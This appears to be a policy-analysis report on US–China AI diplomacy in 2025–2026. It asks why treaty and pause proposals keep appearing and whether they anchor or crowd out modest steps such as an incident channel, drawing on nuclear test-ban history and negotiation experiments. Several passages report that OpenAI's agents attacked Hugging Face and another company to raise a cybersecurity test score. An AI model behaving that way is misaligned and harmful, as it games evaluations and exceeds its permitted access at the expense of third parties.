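| October 2025 | Ban on superintelligence (Future of Life Institute) | None comparable | Both countries' AI action plans, July |
| November 2025 | Treaty to halt superintelligence (MIRI) | None comparable | Trump and Xi's meeting in Busan, October |
| 4 June 2026 | Conditional pause (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos, 7 April | Agreement in May to hold a dialogue |
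| 28 July 2026 | Tools for pacing (company employees) | OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July | Xi's speech in Shanghai, 17 July |
| 12 September 2026 | Pacing (Amodei) | The July incidents | Bessent's "We can't pause", 8 September |
| 14 September 2026 | Talks on pacing (Center for American Progress) | The July incidents | AI talks due on 20 September |
| 6 October 2026 | Slowdown backed by trade threats (Salib) | The July incidents | September summit |
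| 17 November 2026 | Mutual restraint (Martin and Kelly) | The July incidents | Shenzhen meeting due on 19 November |

### Shocks, summits and government positions

Two announcements did the most to prompt the proposals of 2026. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and at least one other company to score higher on a cybersecurity test, Axios reports.

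People inside the companies reacted fastest. The employees published their letter a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and Altman called the attack the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Amodei wanted a slower pace because of the speed-up in AI research and the July attack, not because of a change in Washington or Beijing.

Think tanks and scholars followed the diplomatic calendar more closely. The Center for American Progress published six days before the September talks, and Martin and Kelly published two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The meetings offered a chance to be heard, but the proposals did not track changes in the governments' positions. No burst of proposals followed when those positions softened in Geneva and Lima in 2024, and proposals kept coming when they hardened. Amodei's essay appeared four days after Bessent ruled out a pause, and Salib's appeared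 two weeks after Trump rejected global control of AI at the UN.

The timing of the proposals fits shocks better than it fits government positions, but the table is weak evidence for this. There were so many alarming events in 2026 that almost anything published that year would fall within weeks of one. The long treaty drafts also followed no particular shock, probably because they take months to write.

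Shocks influence governments too, so the two causes are hard to separate. On 24 April, 17 days after the Mythos announcement, a US Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in May. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* treats the model as a very important reason for this. By September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

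A shock can explain why someone writes a proposal in a given month, but not why they propose a treaty rather than a hotline.

### Stakes that make small steps look pointless

One possible reason is the size of the danger. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone may see little use in an alert channel. If so, the people most afraid of AI would usually favor the most ambitious proposals.

Much of the evidence fits. Scher and colleagues begin with the risk of human extinction. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the employees' letter, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

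But fear does not always lead to large demands, because people who share a fear can still disagree about what governments will accept. In 2025 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called for the two countries to cooperate on "the existential risks of AI". A year later, in the collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao recommended expert talks, better communication about incidents and discussions of safety testing.

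Small measures can still be worthwhile when the risk is large. A treaty with a one in a hundred chance of removing a 10% risk of extinction lowers that risk by a tenth of a percentage point on average. A small measure that the governments were certain to adopt would do as much good if it cut the risk from 10% to 9.9%. An alert channel might reduce the risk by less than that, but someone has to estimate its effect before dismissing it.

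### The nuclear model

The control of nuclear weapons is the one famous example that people can copy when they want to control a dangerous technology. If that example drives the ambitious proposals for AI, we would expect them to borrow nuclear institutions and treaty clauses even where AI differs from nuclear weapons. We would also expect writers who start from another comparison to recommend something else.

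Supporters of ambitious proposals often borrow from Cold War diplomacy. Belfield proposes an "IAEA for AI" and an "NPT for AI", after the nuclear inspection agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and MIRI adapted many of the articles in its proposed agreement from arms control treaties. When Anthropic called for a way to pause, its co-founder Jack Clark pointed to rivals who had managed to limit nuclear weapons, according to Quartz (2026). The blog Continuations answers doubts about verification by noting that the United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other either, and suggests that Trump could reshape his legacy as Nixon did by going to China.

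Other comparisons lead to different proposals. Yang (2026) wrote *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* two days after the September summit. Unlike a missile, a pathogen can escape from a careful laboratory and harm that laboratory's own country first. The comparison suggests mostly modest measures, such as containment standards, early warning and shared samples.

People who use the nuclear comparison often know its limits. Anthropic said that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that their inputs have many other uses, and that whoever secretly continued while others stopped could take the lead. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which opposes a pause, doubts that governments would let rivals inspect their advanced software and hardware. According to Geopolitechs, checking a frontier model thoroughly may require access to its parameters, code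 and training data, and Chinese experts fear that foreign testers would use such access to spy. Unlike an inspector who counts missiles, a tester who copied a model's parameters would have the model itself.

The nuclear example therefore explains the form of many proposals better than it explains why people make them. It has been available since the 1940s, but campaigners applied it to AI only when they thought the danger was close.

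### Reading Chinese statements as offers

Americans who want a deal might also be mistaking Chinese statements of concern for a willingness to accept limits. If so, they would quote the concern, leave out the conditions attached to it, and write proposals soon after encouraging speeches.

MIRI's memo on promising signals from China presents its quotations as evidence that Chinese officials and prominent figures want to coordinate on AI. Comparing three of the quotations with fuller texts gives a mixed result.

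MIRI quotes Xi Jinping's July 2026 call for laws, monitoring and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control". The quotation is accurate, but it stops just before Xi asks countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", his complaint about American restrictions. The July edition of MIRI's memo also introduced the passage on forestalling loss of control by saying Xi had warned that AI "could escape human control". This overstated what Xi said, and MIRI had removed it by October.

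MIRI's memo includes Ambassador Zhang Jun's July 2023 lines about a "runaway wild horse" and a "stop button". It leaves out his accusation, in *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), that "a certain developed country" was seeking technological hegemony and obstructing other countries' development. It also leaves out his statement that leading technology companies should avoid developing or using risky technologies that might have serious negative consequences. That statement would have helped MIRI's case, because it comes closer to accepting a limit on development than the lines MIRI chose.

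MIRI quotes Chinese Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's January 2025 warning that reckless competition would create a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore, and includes his insistence on the UN. *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), an official summary from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, has the same warning in slightly different English and adds that China develops AI mainly for its economy and is confident of managing it well. Ding recommended regulation as a way to keep developing AI, comparing safety rules to a car's brakes because a driver who trusts the brakes feels safe pressing the accelerator.

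The memo also quotes Premier Li Qiang accurately but with too little context. In July 2025, Li asked for a global framework "as soon as possible", and in the same speech he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Cyprus Mail, 2025).

The quotations in MIRI's memo show that senior Chinese officials have talked for years about losing control of AI and want international rules. None of the quoted officials offers to limit Chinese developers, and most of the context missing from the memo concerns American conduct that Beijing wants changed. A reader who saw only the memo would probably overestimate how easily the two countries could agree.

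It is less clear that such misreading produces the proposals. MIRI was still gathering statements for the memo in 2026, months after publishing its treaty, and the drafters had written that neither government was worried enough to sign. Amodei did not mistake Chinese speeches for an offer, since he wants tighter chip controls. MIRI seems to use the statements mainly to persuade Americans that talks are worth trying.

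### Promises that depend on someone else

Saying "We would stop if they would" can make a speaker look responsible while requiring almost nothing of them. A company that expects its rivals to refuse doesn't expect to have to keep the promise. If that is why companies make such offers, we would expect them to fight rules that could bind them soon and never to stop on their own.

Anthropic's June 2026 offer to pause depended on laboratories in several countries verifiably pausing too. The CFR article on the offer calls this an extremely complex process of arms control. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* notes that the company did not promise to stop alone.

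Companies' lobbying supports the suspicion. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Massachusetts could enact an audit law without China's agreement, so a company's position on that law is a better test of its sincerity than its position on a global pause.

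Other conduct by AI companies is evidence against it. OpenAI interrupted its training after the July attack, and *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (Chandran, 2026) calls OpenAI the first major AI company to pause training a model voluntarily because of safety concerns. Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Both steps were sacrifices, though far smaller than a long halt would be.

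Governments make conditional offers too. Fu Cong risked very little when he said China would join nuclear talks if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. Bessent used a similar condition to refuse, saying America can't pause because China won't.

A conditional promise can still be sincere, as in a stag hunt. We can judge it by whether the speaker has named the evidence that would meet the condition and started building the means to collect it. Bessent has done neither in public. Anthropic's evaluators are a start, but only inside American companies.

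### What authors gain

Ambitious proposals may keep coming back because they serve the interests of the people who make them. A large idea can bring its author readers, grants and invitations, and the author loses little if governments ignore it. A leading company might also like rules that hold back its challengers.

Amodei's proposal served Anthropic's interests in some ways. Karpf points out that the company had just had two consecutive profitable quarters, was preparing to sell shares to the public and spoke of a potential market worth $30 trillion. A warning that AI is dangerously powerful can also serve as an advertisement, and a slowdown among companies would help whichever company was ahead when it began.

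The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had the opposite incentive. He left the company in September rather than contribute to what he saw as a race to build systems people might not be able to control. The employees who asked for tools to slow their own industry also had money at stake, since investors pay for fast progress.

The evidence is thinner for think tanks and campaigners. A proper test would compare the grants and audiences that similar authors attract with ambitious and modest proposals. It would also have to account for the rewards for modest proposals, since experts who want to keep advising officials, or to keep getting visas for meetings in Beijing, have good reason not to propose anything that would offend either government.

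Incentives like these are a reason to check an argument more carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, and that is true no matter who profits from a slowdown. A compute cap is also just as hard to verify whether or not its proponents gain financially from it.

### Experts who cannot commit their governments

Chinese and American experts have met unofficially for years in what diplomats call Track II dialogues. If these meetings produce the ambitious proposals, we would expect experts from both countries to agree on limits that their governments reject, and writers to mistake this for agreement between the countries.

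Scientists come closest to that pattern. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior researchers from China and the West. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels describes their September 2024 meeting in Venice, attended by Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, and compares it to the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned about nuclear weapons. In Venice, the group called for research into verification and for international agreements to prepare for AI emergencies. At an earlier meeting in Beijing, in March 2024, it had agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The rule on self-improvement would limit what companies may build, and neither government has adopted it.

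Policy scholars ask for much less. The collection by Xiao and colleagues draws on 14 rounds of talks that Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held since October 2019. In it, Sun Chenghao calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and advises against rushing into substantive military talks. He suggests persuading Britain, France and Russia to keep nuclear weapons under human control too. Neither he nor Xiao Qian proposes a compute cap or a pause. Sun also says the two countries should not form a "G2" to run AI for everyone else, which is close to what MIRI's Executive Council would do.

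The experts don't even consistently agree on what safety means. A participant in several of these dialogues, writing in Geopolitechs, found the Chinese side concerned mostly with chip restrictions, content rules and copyright, and the American side with catastrophe and loss of control. Some Americans suggested building a shutdown switch into both countries' frontier models. Some Chinese participants replied that America seeks limits when its lead is small and applies pressure when it is large. Others doubted that a future Congress or president would keep an American promise.

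So the scientists' statements may encourage some ambitious proposals, but the longest-running policy dialogue has produced modest ones. Joint statements also overstate agreement, because people who disagree don't sign. The statements still have some value in Beijing. According to MIRI, Yao helps lead China's AI safety institute along with Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, who signed the 2023 call for a pause. Officials are likely to hear their views, although none of them can commit the Chinese government.

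### Drafts that wait for a crisis

People who write ambitious proposals give a different explanation. They think politicians will accept strict limits only after a frightening event, and will then have little time to design them, so somebody should do it beforehand. The economist Milton Friedman made the same argument in 1982, when he wrote that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas already lying around.

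Many recent proposals rest on this reasoning. In their letter, the employees asked for tools to slow AI before anyone needs them, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development*. The Institute for Progress wants governments to create "option value", the ability to slow down later if they decide to. The Strategic Foresight Group launched a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks in Geneva in July 2026. GCSP's *The essential convergence* (2026) describes the aim as a practical framework "before a major crisis compels action". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-speaking tree.

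If this is why the proposals keep coming back, some detailed drafts should appear when nothing alarming has just happened, as the treaty texts of 2023 and 2025 did. We should also expect drafters to admit that governments aren't ready to sign, as Scher and colleagues do.

The history of nuclear testing offers an unusually clean comparison for judging whether the strategy works. On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties at a disarmament conference in Geneva, and the Soviet Union rejected both. One would have banned all nuclear tests and provided for on-site inspections, while the other would have banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, and needed no inspectors.

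The Cuban missile crisis followed in October. The next July, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the partial ban after ten days in Moscow, using much of the 1962 text. They did not agree on a full ban. The United States had wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Nikita Khrushchev had offered no more than three. Governments did not sign a full ban until 1996.

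The two drafts had the same authors, the same date and the same crisis behind them. The Soviet refusal in 1962 was a poor guide to what Moscow would sign a year later, which supports people who keep writing proposals that governments have turned down. But fear of war did not make Soviet leaders willing to admit more inspectors, so the crisis revived only the draft that each side could check from outside with its own instruments.

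The response to the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 shows how quickly governments can adopt a prepared text when it requires little of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had voluntary guidelines from 1985 on reporting accidents that might spread radiation abroad. Governments turned these into a binding convention by September 1986, and it took effect the next month. But they left the reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary.

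A halt to frontier AI resembles the full test ban, because each government would need access to the other's territory. The summer of 2026 was a small trial of whether a shock would make governments accept such a proposal. MIRI's treaty was eight months old when OpenAI disclosed the July attack, and two months later the governments chose an alert channel instead. Defenders of the treaty can fairly answer that the shock was too small, since, as Amodei concedes, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But they could give the same answer after every incident, so the argument would be more convincing if they said beforehand how bad an accident would have to be to change the governments' minds.

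Draft AI agreements also go out of date faster than draft test bans. The 1962 text was still usable a year later because an atmospheric nuclear explosion was just as easy to define. A limit set in FLOP needs rewriting every year as developers learn to train models with less computing power. Inspection methods that both countries had already tried out would probably stay useful for longer. The failure of the full test ban in 1963 suggests that negotiators would also need those methods more than a finished text.

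## Do ambitious demands help or displace smaller measures?

Keeping a treaty draft ready for a crisis does no harm if smaller measures go ahead in the meantime. A prominent treaty campaign might even help them, by making a measure such as an alert channel between the two governments seem modest in comparison. But if the campaign makes the alert channel less likely, the world could end up with neither the channel nor a treaty.

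### Two predictions that could fail

Anchoring occurs when a large opening demand pulls the final settlement towards it. If it works in negotiations over AI, the United States and China would agree on modest measures more often after a prominent, very ambitious demand than at other times, and those agreements would go further than the negotiators first intended.

Crowding out happens when work on one proposal makes another less likely to be adopted. If ambitious demands crowd out modest measures, the modest measures should stall while the demands are prominent. Officials might run out of time for the small measure, suspect it is a step towards the large one, or walk out over the large one and abandon both.

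If modest measures advance just as often when no one is making a large demand, then large demands don't help them through anchoring. If modest measures stay on schedule despite large demands, or were already delayed before those demands were made, then large demands aren't crowding them out. Large demands could also help some modest measures and crowd out others.

### The arithmetic

A treaty campaign might be worthwhile even if it makes smaller measures less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a treaty is worth 100 units and the campaign gives it a 1% chance, which adds 1 unit on average. A modest measure worth 2 units with a 40% chance adds 0.8. If the campaign halves the modest measure's chance, it takes away 0.4 units, leaving a net gain of 0.6. But if the campaign gives the treaty only a 0.1% chance, it adds just 0.1 units while still taking away 0.4, a net loss of 0.3.

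The table gives the campaign's net effect under different assumptions. The last column assumes that anchoring raises the modest measure's chance from 40% to 50%.

| Chance the campaign gives the treaty | It halves the modest measure's chance | It has no effect on the modest measure | It raises the modest measure's chance to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.6 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| 0.4% | 0 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
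| 0.1% | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

Nobody knows any of these numbers well. The treaty's chance is especially hard to estimate, because people can't learn from experience whether a rare event has a chance of 1% or 0.1%. The figure should also include only the chance that the campaign adds, not the chance that a disaster would produce a treaty without it. If the modest measure is worth 5 units instead of 2, halving its chance lowers its expected value by 1.0, which cancels the gain in the top row.

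It is easier to study how ambitious demands affect smaller measures than to estimate a treaty's chance of success, because psychologists have run experiments on large demands and the US and China have a short record of dealings on AI.

### Experiments on opening demands

In *First offers as anchors*, Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) ran three experiments in which pairs of people bargained over a price. The side that made the first offer got the better deal. The advantage was large, between 1.1 and 1.5 standard deviations, but each group had only 16 to 20 pairs. It shrank to between 0.3 and 0.5 when the other side focused on information that weighed against the offer, such as their own target price. A well-prepared negotiator can therefore resist most of this effect.

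*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker et al., 2025) combined 374 results from 90 studies. When negotiators reached a deal, those who had opened with an ambitious offer did better by 1.14 standard deviations than those who had opened with a moderate one. The true effect is probably smaller, because journals prefer to publish positive results. Some corrections for this reduced the estimate to between 0.3 and 0.6. Ambitious first offers also increased the rate of failed negotiations by 0.42 standard deviations, though this figure comes from only seven studies.

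Petrowsky and colleagues also ran two experiments with 2,121 people. In one, participants tried to buy a pharmaceutical plant for no more than $25 million, and the seller's opening price ranged from $21 million to $36 million. Higher opening prices led to higher counteroffers, but also made buyers angrier and more likely to expect the talks to fail. Opening offers had less effect on counteroffers in the other experiment, where the two sides had several issues to settle.

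*Starting high and ending with nothing* (2012) studied extreme offers. In its first experiment, with 160 participants, many more negotiations ended without a deal when the opening demand was £280 than when it was £140, a difference of 1.09 standard deviations. Powerful and weak negotiators were equally offended, but the weak ones walked away. If this carried over to governments, the side with fewer chips would be more likely to leave.

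Aggressive openings can also damage later talks. *Winning a battle but losing the war* found that negotiators who used anchoring won more in a single deal but left their counterparts less willing to negotiate with them again. The US and China will have to deal with each other on AI for years, so losing that willingness could matter more than getting a better first agreement.

*The remarkable robustness of the first-offer effect* reports that when pairs negotiated over several issues at once, making the first offer helped by 0.60 standard deviations on issues where the two sides wanted opposite things, but by only 0.13 where they wanted the same thing. An alert channel is closer to an issue where both sides want the same thing, because neither government wants to mistake an accident for an attack. A large opening demand would therefore probably do little to improve the channel.

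### Experiments on radical campaigns

The most ambitious demands come mostly from campaigners and companies, who take no part in the negotiations. Research on social movements is closer to their situation. Researchers in that field study whether a radical group makes a moderate group with the same cause look more reasonable or discredits the whole cause.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments, with 2,772 people in total, to test whether a radical group changes support for a moderate one (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*). Participants read about one group of activists and then about a moderate group, whose description never changed. In the climate experiment, the first group either marched peacefully or damaged property and threw stones at the cars of oil company staff. Support for the moderate group was 69.3 out of 100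 after the peaceful version and 73.2 after the violent one.

Simpson and colleagues separately varied the first group's demand, which was to end the use of fossil fuels either within a year or over 15 years. The more radical demand had no significant effect on support for the moderate group. This weakens the case that a call to halt AI will make an alert channel more popular, because the AI proposals combine radical demands with polite tactics such as letters, essays and draft treaties.

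The experiments probably favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other, which sharpens the contrast. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports similar experiments with 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. A radical group raised support for the moderates in the British experiment, but in the American one it lowered support for the radicals instead.

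Small measures can also displace large ones. In one survey experiment, 70% of respondents supported a carbon tax when it was the only policy on offer, but only 55% did when they could also choose a scheme that signed households up for green electricity by default. The drop disappeared in a later experiment when researchers told people how little the scheme would achieve. Similarly, an alert channel could weaken support for a treaty if the public believed the channel had dealt with the danger. People who want both would do well to describe the channel's limits plainly.

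### From the laboratory to two governments

Governments bargain under very different conditions from the people in these studies. Of the 374 results that Petrowsky and colleagues collected, 366 came from written scenarios, laboratories or classrooms, and 357 came from people who negotiated only once. American and Chinese officials meet repeatedly, negotiate over many issues at once and arrive with instructions from their leaders. The evidence on failed talks is also weak. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2021) found that the exercises researchers use to study deadlock push people towards agreement.

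Negotiators can also settle on a price between two offers, but policies often have no midpoint. A buyer who faces a demand for $36 million can offer $30 million, but an alert channel is not a smaller version of a treaty to halt superintelligence. Anchoring should therefore work best on proposals that contain a number. For example, a demand to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP might draw a counteroffer of 10^26, if either government were willing to discuss a ceiling.

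An opening offer also has to come from somebody who can carry it out. When a seller asks for $36 million, the buyer knows that paying will secure the plant. MIRI can't promise that the United States will stop training models, and Chinese officials know it. Its treaty might still influence them by changing what American voters or officials consider reasonable, but that effect would be less direct and weaker than the one in the experiments.

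A proposal needs much less authority behind it to arouse suspicion than to anchor a negotiation. China's Commerce Ministry responded to Amodei's essay as though it were American policy, so even an outsider with no power to make an offer can make Beijing wary. This is a reason to take crowding out seriously even where anchoring looks unlikely.

### The test ban

The partial test ban of 1963 is weaker support for large demands than it seems. Negotiators who had aimed at a full ban got a useful part of it, but that part had been on offer for four years. In April 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to begin with a ban on tests in the atmosphere, and Khrushchev turned him down within two weeks. Khrushchev also refused a similar offer from the United States and Britain in September 1961. The draft that Moscow rejected in August 1962 was the third attempt.

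During the delay, the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 after a pause of almost three years, and the next month it set off the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. If pursuing a full ban caused the delay, this is a serious case of an ambitious demand displacing a smaller measure.

The demand for a full nuclear test ban was probably only part of the reason the Soviet Union refused a partial one. Soviet negotiators did say that they wanted to ban every test, but their country was also behind in nuclear weapons and had new designs to try, which gave it reason to refuse even a partial ban. The negotiators reached agreement quickly in July 1963 once they set the full ban aside, so the demand for it seems to have helped mainly by producing a draft text and several years of work on detecting explosions.

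The partial test ban may then have displaced a full ban, as the green electricity scheme displaced the carbon tax. Fallout had been the public's main complaint, and underground tests released much less of it. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the partial ban than before it.

The hotline is a clearer example of a large demand displacing a smaller measure. In 1962 Moscow would accept better communications only as part of its disarmament programme, and the hotline became possible after Moscow dropped that condition.

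### The zero option

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is much better evidence for anchoring. In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe, and NATO planned to respond with American missiles in Europe. On 18 November 1981, President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if Moscow dismantled all of its intermediate-range missiles. Critics dismissed this "zero option" as a proposal designed to fail, since it asked Moscow to scrap existing weapons in exchange for weapons the United States had not yet deployed. Alexander Haig, Reagan's secretary of state, had argued against it.

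Few opening demands in arms control have come as close to the final result as the zero option. The treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed six years later went slightly further, because it also covered shorter-range missiles. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

On a walk in the mountains near Geneva in July 1982, the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise that would have left each side with 75 launchers in Europe. Both governments rejected it. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when the American missiles began to arrive, and talks did not resume until March 1985. The zero option's supporters went more than five years after the 1982 compromise without either the large agreement or the smaller one.

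It's hard to say how much the opening demand contributed to the final treaty. Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and wanted to cut military spending. By then the United States also had missiles in Europe that it could offer to remove. Without those missiles, and with an older Soviet leader, the same demand might have achieved nothing.

The breakdown did not stop every smaller measure. In July 1984, while the missile talks were suspended, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to modernise their hotline so that it could send documents and maps, an improvement both governments wanted.

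Both treaties are famous because they succeeded, so they make large demands look better than they are. The Baruch Plan was at least as ambitious but produced no agreement. In each of these cases a government made the large demand, and no government has yet demanded a limit on frontier AI.

### Modest measures since 2023

The record on AI is short, but its dates allow a rough test of whether ambitious demands help or displace smaller measures. The table lists the main smaller measures that appear in an official plan or that someone has proposed as a joint US–China effort.

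| Measure | When it was proposed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Official talks on AI | November 2023, when Biden and Xi agreed to hold them | One round in May 2024, then none until September 2026 |
| Incident alerts | July 2025, in outline, in China's action plan; September 2026, by Bessent | Announced on 25 September 2026, without public rules for using the channel |
| Shared testing methods | July 2025, in outline, in China's action plan; July 2026, by MacCarthy and Schonander | Bessent expected an exchange in November 2026, but neither government has reported one |
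| An agreed definition of a security threat | 30 August 2026, by an account affiliated with Chinese state television; 14 September, by the Center for American Progress | Not adopted |
| Published safety research | 14 September 2026, by the Center for American Progress | Not adopted as a joint policy |

The longest delay was in the official talks. The Geneva meeting did not lead to a second round, which MacCarthy and Schonander blame on the mismatched delegations. The US presidential election came six months after the meeting. Campaigners had already published a treaty draft and a plan for a joint laboratory, but nothing suggests that either came up in Geneva or worried the officials there.

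Trump took office in January 2025, and that spring the United States and China raised tariffs on each other to more than 100%. They held no AI talks that year. The change of government and the trade dispute explain this better than the most prominent ambitious demands of 2025, the statement against superintelligence and MIRI's proposed treaty. Those appeared in October and November, after more than nine months without talks, so they can't have caused the lack of talks, although they might have helped to prolong it.

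Shared testing has been slow partly because governments chose to do it without China. In November 2024, several countries launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share research and build common methods for testing models. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that China was not a founding member. Its exclusion kept Chinese testers out of the obvious forum for this work, and had nothing to do with proposals for a pause or a treaty.

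Disputes over export controls and distillation are the main rival explanation for whatever stalled in 2026. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress warned both sides against spending all their time on American complaints about copied models and Chinese complaints about chips. The missing November exchange also fits this explanation. Washington tightened its rules on rented chips on 16 November, and the officials responsible for the AI dialogue were also preparing a summit that was mostly about trade. Amodei's second essay can't have caused the exchange to be missed, since he published it on 30 November.

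### When a small measure is tied to a large one

Of the smaller measures, a shared definition of a security threat is the most likely to be displaced. The Chinese post had called only for a distinction between real dangers and ordinary competition, but the Center for American Progress made the definition a trigger for slowing AI development. Agreeing on the definition would then have meant agreeing in advance to a limit on development, which the White House opposed.

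Three of the center's five recommendations mentioned pacing: the definition, a working group and a joint statement by the two presidents. The governments adopted none of these as proposed. Of the two that did not depend on pacing, an emergency line and the publication of safety research, the governments adopted the emergency line. They also set a date for another exchange of views, much as the center had wanted for its working group, but left out pacing.

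Five recommendations are too few to prove anything, and the research proposal wasn't adopted even though it was separate from pacing. Still, the result resembles what happened to the hotline in 1962. The small measures that survived were ones a government could accept without moving towards the large one.

MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone any talk of restricting open-weight models for a similar reason. They expect Beijing to see pressure for restrictions as a disguised attempt to hold back Chinese companies. A campaigner could accept the postponement without giving up the goal.

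### Eleven days in September

If ambitious demands crowd out smaller measures by raising suspicion, the effect was most likely to appear in September 2026. On 14 September, Beijing denounced Amodei's call for a slowdown as a bid for American hegemony. Amodei had combined the call with tighter chip controls, which made it about as offensive to Beijing as an outside proposal could be. The AI talks still went ahead on 20 September, and the two governments announced the incident channel on 25 September.

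This is good evidence that a provocative demand from an outsider need not block a small measure that both governments want. It doesn't show that a demand from the White House would be as harmless. Trump had rejected the slowdown himself, so Chinese officials could accept the channel without suspecting that it would lead to Amodei's plan. Both leaders also wanted results from the summit, and the channel was easy to deliver.

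There is less evidence that Amodei's demand helped. ABC News reported that recent remarks by him and Altman, including an OpenAI statement calling for secure channels between governments, "helped set the stage" for the summit. But Trump and Xi had agreed in May to hold a dialogue, before Anthropic's conditional pause, the employees' letter or the essay. A Reuters report quoted by the Center for American Progress suggests that American officials had modest aims before the talks. They wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to police themselves and share information.

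Other demands and agreements fit the anchoring explanation only loosely. The pause letter of March 2023 came eight months before Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks. Their statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024 followed no comparably prominent demand. The demands of late 2025, a statement and a draft treaty, came about six months before the next agreement on AI, which was reached five weeks after Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos. Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face alarmed both campaigners and officials, so these events could have produced both the large demands and the small agreements without either causing the other.

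The large proposals also didn't take much attention away from the small ones in public. On 23 September Amodei asked the UN Security Council to start with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. According to Roytburg, he wanted governments to develop ways of checking each other's promises next, and then a global alert system. Altman asked at the same meeting for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Bessent had proposed the channel to Chinese officials three days earlier, so neither speech prompted his offer, but the best-known supporters of a slowdown were not competing with it. Nobody has measured how less famous people, such as the few specialists who could write either a treaty or reporting rules, spent their time.

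The halving in the earlier calculation therefore looks too pessimistic for a measure that stands alone. If a campaign by outsiders reduced the channel's chance from 40% to 38%, expected value would fall by only 0.04, and the campaign would make up for that loss if it gave the treaty a 0.04% chance. A halving is easier to believe for a measure that campaigners have tied to a slowdown, but they can avoid most of that loss by asking for the two separately.
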